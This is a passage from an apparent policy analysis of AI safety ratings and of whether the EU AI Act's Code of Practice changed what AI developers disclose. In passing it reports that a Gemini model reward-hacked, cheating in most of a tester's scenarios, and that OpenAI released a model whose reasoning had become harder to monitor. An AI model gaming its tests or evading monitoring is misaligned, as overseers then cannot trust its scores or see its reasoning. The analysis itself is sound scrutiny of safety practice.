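| Alibaba | 6th | D | Middle group | 6th |
| xAI | 7th | D | Joint last | 3rd |
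| DeepSeek | 8th | D- | Middle group | 8th |
| Mistral | 9th | D- | Bottom group | 9th |

The results differ most for xAI, which came third on the dashboard but did badly in both indices. Its models gave relatively few harmful answers in the dashboard's tests, but the company published little and, in the view of the Future of Life Institute, had no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to its release decisions. A business would find the dashboard more useful for choosing a model that refuses dangerous requests, and the institute's index more useful for judging how xAI would handle a newly discovered danger.

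A company's rank can also depend on which behaviour a test measures. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's scenarios for reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to get a good score. Yet Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting prompt injection. These are different models, so some of the contrast may come from the models rather than the tests.

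The treatment of capability can reverse a ranking too. Emmerson and colleagues let readers count a model's general ability against it, because a capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight that the reader gives to capability, the combined score is:

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose a strong model scores 80 for safety and 58 for capability, and a weak model scores 60 and 20. If capability is ignored, the strong model wins 80 to 60. If low capability counts as much as safety, the weak model wins about 69 to 58. Neither weighting is wrong, but a newspaper that printed only one ranking would give readers the impression that the matter was settled.

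Anthropic came first in three of the ratings, but this agreement also calls for some caution. The AI Safety Index's experts read the same public frameworks that SaferAI scored, so those two ratings are not fully independent. The dashboard's tests of the models are more independent.

### Whether the EU rules have changed what developers publish

Much of what the Code asks for was already common among leading developers. In July 2025, shortly before the Act's duties began, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. A relevant passage does not prove that a company carried out the whole measure, and the paper did not assess legal compliance.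 But the findings suggest that the Code would change practice less at the leading companies than at others.

Scores have improved little since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in the same month as the mapping, and seven of the companies it scored also appear in the 2026 edition. Six of them improved, but none by more than 0.26 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65.

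The score changes don't correspond to which companies signed the Code. Meta and DeepSeek have not signed it, and both improved. xAI signed the safety chapter and its score almost halved, while Mistral signed the whole Code and came last. The comparison is rough, because the institute changed its indicators between the two editions and grades much more than disclosure. Still, if the Code had led its signatories to publish much more safety information, the scores would probably have shown some sign of it.

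Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies. The difference came mostly from information about how customers may use a model, not from test results. It may also reflect which companies chose to sign. IBM, for example, was already unusually open before it signed.

The companies' frameworks are the best evidence that the new laws have had an effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the EU and the United States. OpenAI labelled one document the public summary that the Code calls for, and that document would probably not exist in its present form without the new laws.

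Fuller frameworks are not necessarily stronger. The same index found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

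It is too early to tell whether the threat of a fine makes developers publish more, because all of the evidence on disclosure predates enforcement. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could impose fines. The two later sources, the dashboard and Gray Swan's tracker, measure how models behave rather than what companies disclose.

### Other explanations for the changes

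California's law is the most serious alternative explanation for the fuller frameworks. It took effect during the same period, it gives developers less choice about publishing than the Code does, and most of the companies are American.

The contents of the frameworks give some clues about which law influenced them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. The manipulation section points to the EU, because harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks and does not fit easily into California's law, which is about catastrophic risks. The internal deployment section fits California's law better, because that law expressly covers internal deployment. But OpenAI has also signed the Code, and its public summary has no risk tiers for manipulation, so the EU's influence is uneven at best.

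Some of the most informative publications of 2026 were responses to incidents. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts after the July attack on Hugging Face, although neither the Act nor the Code required them. But the attack can't explain framework changes that the institute had already recorded by early June.

Competition can increase or reduce disclosure. Business customers want evidence before they buy, and when Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, OpenAI soon promised the same. But some companies made their promises to pause conditional on what their competitors do. Competition may therefore explain why companies publish more test results while promising less, but it cannot easily explain a general increase in openness.

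Developers also have more to report when their models are more capable. A company whose model can break into a well-known browser has to run more tests and explain more safeguards than a company with a weaker model. A long system card is therefore not evidence that the Act is working. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was already about sixty pages long, more than a year before the Act came into force.

Researchers could better distinguish between these explanations by looking at published results on manipulation. If signatories began to publish many more of these results after August 2026 and other companies with equally capable models did not, the EU rules would be the most likely cause. It would also help to repeat the 2025 mapping with today's documents, as long as test results were recorded separately from promises.

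The EU rules, together with California's law, have probably influenced what companies write in their frameworks. There is no good evidence yet that the EU rules have led companies to publish more test results.

### Providers choose the criteria by which others judge them

Martino Lena argues that under the Code, providers still largely decide what counts as relevant evidence and how to describe it. A provider can therefore meet the requirements while disclosing little. She is mainly concerned about value judgements that look like technical details, such as OpenAI's choice to count Astra's refusals as successes in some tests of dangerous knowledge.

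A stronger example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Readers can recalculate the refusal scores because OpenAI published both versions, but, as Martino Lena points out, better science alone will not settle questions like how much monitorability a developer should be willing to lose.

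The ratings support her concern. SaferAI's researchers gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

Her proposed taxonomy, maintained by the AI Office, would list the points in a model's life at which developers have to make such judgements. It could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. For each point, a provider would disclose its decision and the principle behind it. In Astra's case, OpenAI might have to state how much loss of monitorability it considered acceptable, and why. The AI Office could then compare providers, identify regular outliers and challenge their choices. Martino Lena wants this in the next revision of the Code, and thinks the Office could build a first version from already public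 documents.

The Code already makes signatories define risk tiers and justify their decisions, but each does so in its own terms, which makes comparison difficult. One objection to fixed standards is that developers understand their models best and that the standards would soon be out of date. Martino Lena largely accepts this, so her taxonomy would not set any.

A more serious problem is that providers could fill in the taxonomy with stock phrases, such as "we balanced safety against usefulness". The AI Office would have to reject such answers, and it has few staff. People would also disagree about which decisions belong in the taxonomy, because most choices about testing are partly technical. Even so, a common taxonomy would help the Office ask every provider the same questions. It would help the public less unless providers also published their answers.

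### Legal exposure may make companies publish less

A bad test result could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and a developer in California also risks a fine if it violates its own published framework. For the company's lawyers, the safest framework is therefore one that promises very little.

The frameworks contain a lot of hedged language, as one would expect if companies were worried about this. SaferAI's researchers found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. They also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification.

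Legal exposure may have made vague language more of a problem, but such language was common before these laws existed. The commitments the companies made in Seoul in 2024, which carried no legal penalty, also used "as appropriate". The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that technical uncertainty is another reason for a company to keep its options open.

The argument is weaker for test results. OpenAI published unfavourable findings about Astra from several outside testers, although it faces more legal scrutiny than most developers. The three companies with the best grades for information sharing are also among the largest and could lose a great deal in court. Developers can also face legal penalties for withholding information, not only for disclosing it.

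Regulators can reduce the remaining problem without giving companies immunity. The AI Office could say that candid risk ratings do not count as admissions of wrongdoing, as the Code does for incident reports. California could clarify that a developer does not violate its framework by openly replacing a measure with one that works better.

### Confidential reports may replace public ones

A company could send the AI Office a full Model Report, decide that it had done its duty, and publish only a few paragraphs. If critics complained, it could answer that the regulator had seen the full report.

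The leading developers have shown little sign of this so far. OpenAI has promised to send Model Reports to the AI Office, but its public card for Astra is still long and includes results that embarrass the company. Once a company has written the confidential report, publishing a version of it takes relatively little extra work. The company also has to satisfy customers, researchers and Californian officials, who do not receive the Model Report.

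The fall in the Transparency Index between 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence of replacement, even though the Act's duties began during that period. The fall was large for Meta, which has not signed the Code, and much of the index concerns information that a Model Report would not contain. The researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy.

Replacement would be more likely at companies that already publish little. Mistral, for example, received a D- for information sharing. If its models carry systemic risk, the AI Office should be receiving detailed reports on them, but outsiders cannot tell whether those reports exist or are good.

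This would matter even if the AI Office read every report carefully, because errors often come to light only when someone else repeats a test. Reuel and colleagues compared scores that different organisations had published for the same model on the same measure. In 51.9% of cases, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of these differences come from legitimate choices about how to run the test, but a reader who saw only one score would not know there was a difference to explain. The AI Office can run its own tests, but it has the staff to repeat only a few.

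Readers can check whether reporting to the AI Office is replacing public disclosure by comparing each developer's new system card with its last one. If the developer has dropped a test or stopped reporting the number of attempts, readers can ask why. Having given the information to the AI Office would be a reasonable explanation for leaving out the wording of a working jailbreak, but not for leaving out a success rate.
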